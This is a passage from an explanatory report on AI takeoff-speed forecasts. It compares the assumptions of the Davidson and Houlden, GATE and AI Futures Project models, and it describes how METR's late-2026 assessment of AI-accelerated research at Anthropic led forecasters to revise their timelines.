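According to Gan, the 18 months in the hypothetical race are the group's estimate of the time from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose parameters that gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. In his view, then, this automation does little to speed up the fastest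 takeoffs but could keep many others from stalling.

### Where the models disagree

| Assumption | Davidson and Houlden | Davidson's 2023 model and GATE | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, falling to zero at the limits | Ideas get harder to find as software improves | Depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find |
| Experiment compute | Fixed, but extra labour always helps (an elasticity of 1) | Grows, and combines with human and AI labour | Grows, but limits the gain from faster coding |
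| Hardware | No growth | Investment rises, and AI takes over hardware research | Supply grows, but AI does not speed up that growth |
| Safety or policy delay | None | Not among the main inputs | None |
| Main result | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in one | AI that can do all cognitive work in 2040 (2023 model) or 2034 (GATE) | About 1.5 years from automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts |

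Most of the disagreement about speed is about how much more progress better AI researchers can get out of the same experiments. Davidson and Houlden's 15-fold estimate of the initial speed-up assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, which corresponds to ρ = 0 in the CES formula. With a ρ of −0.2, the same labour would speed up software progress about 7.5-fold, and with a ρ of −0.5 only about 3.5-fold. If software progress stayed 3.5 times as fast for a year, that year would bring less than two years of overall progress.

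Research taste matters for the same reason. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, estimated that AI with superhuman coding skills would speed up software progress fivefold, and that AI that also matched the best human researchers would speed it up 417-fold. Both estimates allow for limited compute, so most of the difference comes from the assumed value of choosing better experiments.

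They also asked AI researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the typical answer was 40%. If compute and labour had equal weight in the growth formula, the slowdown would be 68%. So these researchers think compute limits them less than Davidson and Houlden assume, although few of them can have worked under such conditions.

None of the models includes delays for safety, so such delays don't explain the disagreement between them. If companies or governments deliberately slow the work, all of these estimates of takeoff speed will be too fast. Training time is a smaller source of difference. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added training runs to the AI Futures model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), its takeoffs became somewhat slower.

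### What forecasters said before the METR assessment

In a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records on general forecasting questions. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts gave it a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%.

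METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, closer together mainly because the superforecasters raised their estimates. Better scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed the forecasts little, since many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

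The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. They were also not a representative sample of experts in the field. The deadline makes the question stricter than it may sound, because the last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. If progress in 2027 were twice as fast as the 2018 to 2024 average, it would have to be four times as fast in 2028 to qualify. METR's November estimate of a doubling at one company therefore doesn't settle the question, and it used a different measure and a later baseline.

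Larger surveys have problems too. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. If a question's wording can shift the answer by decades, such surveys are little help in deciding whether a takeoff would last one year or five.

### How forecasts changed after November 2026

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and this led several forecasters to expect a much earlier takeoff. The table shows how forecasts at the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, have changed. The April entry comes from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

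| Date of forecast | Whose forecast | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The group's model | AI fully automates coding in 2027 or 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AI fully automates coding in late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI fully automates coding in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Even chance that AI can do all AI research before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | AI that can do all AI research will probably arrive in 2027 |

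In 2025 the group moved its forecast to later dates, mainly because it had changed the model. It said these changes had altered its views more than new evidence about AI had.

By August 2026, its preferred method was to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, the date would be late 2027.

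Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in their November post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the speed-up from AI at Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had judged that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and that the speed-up from AI was well behind the other measures. Their view of the speed-up changed abruptly and now rests mostly on METR's estimate. They wrote the post quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

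Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further, arguing that simply extrapolating the trend would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Much depends on whether the speedup from AI compounds. By METR's central figures, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the gain of 0.7 doubled every five months, progress would be 4.7 times as fast as without AI a year later. If it doubled every ten months, progress would be 2.6 times as fast, and if the gain had been a single jump, it would still be 1.7 times as fast. METR's data do not yet show which of these is closest.

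Other observers changed their views less. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance that AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027 somewhat below 50%. The blogger worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said that METR's report "is missing too much" because of the redactions. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The magazine also notes that most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are probably a few years away.

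The revisions are not independent, because most of them respond to the same report and the forecasters consult one another. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt for comments, and the AI Futures Project used an estimate from Greenblatt in August.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts have missed in both directions. Davidson's 2023 model predicted slower growth in compute and algorithms than occurred. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most of the measures its authors checked in August 2026.

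Greenblatt expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That now looks too low, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule it out, since the low end of its range implies that AI speeds up progress about 1.2-fold. His forecast also fits the usual growth formula. Lifland and colleagues cite his estimate that AI raised research labour 1.7-fold, which would make progress 1.17 times as fast if labour has a weight of half and λ is 0.6. With the same values, AI would have to raise research labour about sixfold to speed up progress 1.7-fold.

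That is half of what Anthropic's staff reported for their best internal model, and far more than Greenblatt estimated. Either AI already helps researchers much more than he thought, or progress depends more on labour than these values imply, or METR's central estimate is too high. If progress does depend more on labour, forecasts based on these values would also underestimate how much further automation would speed it up.

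The newest forecasts may be harder to check. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technology allowed. If AI can't do all AI research by the end of 2027 and companies have paused some of their work, people will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or the pauses slowed progress.
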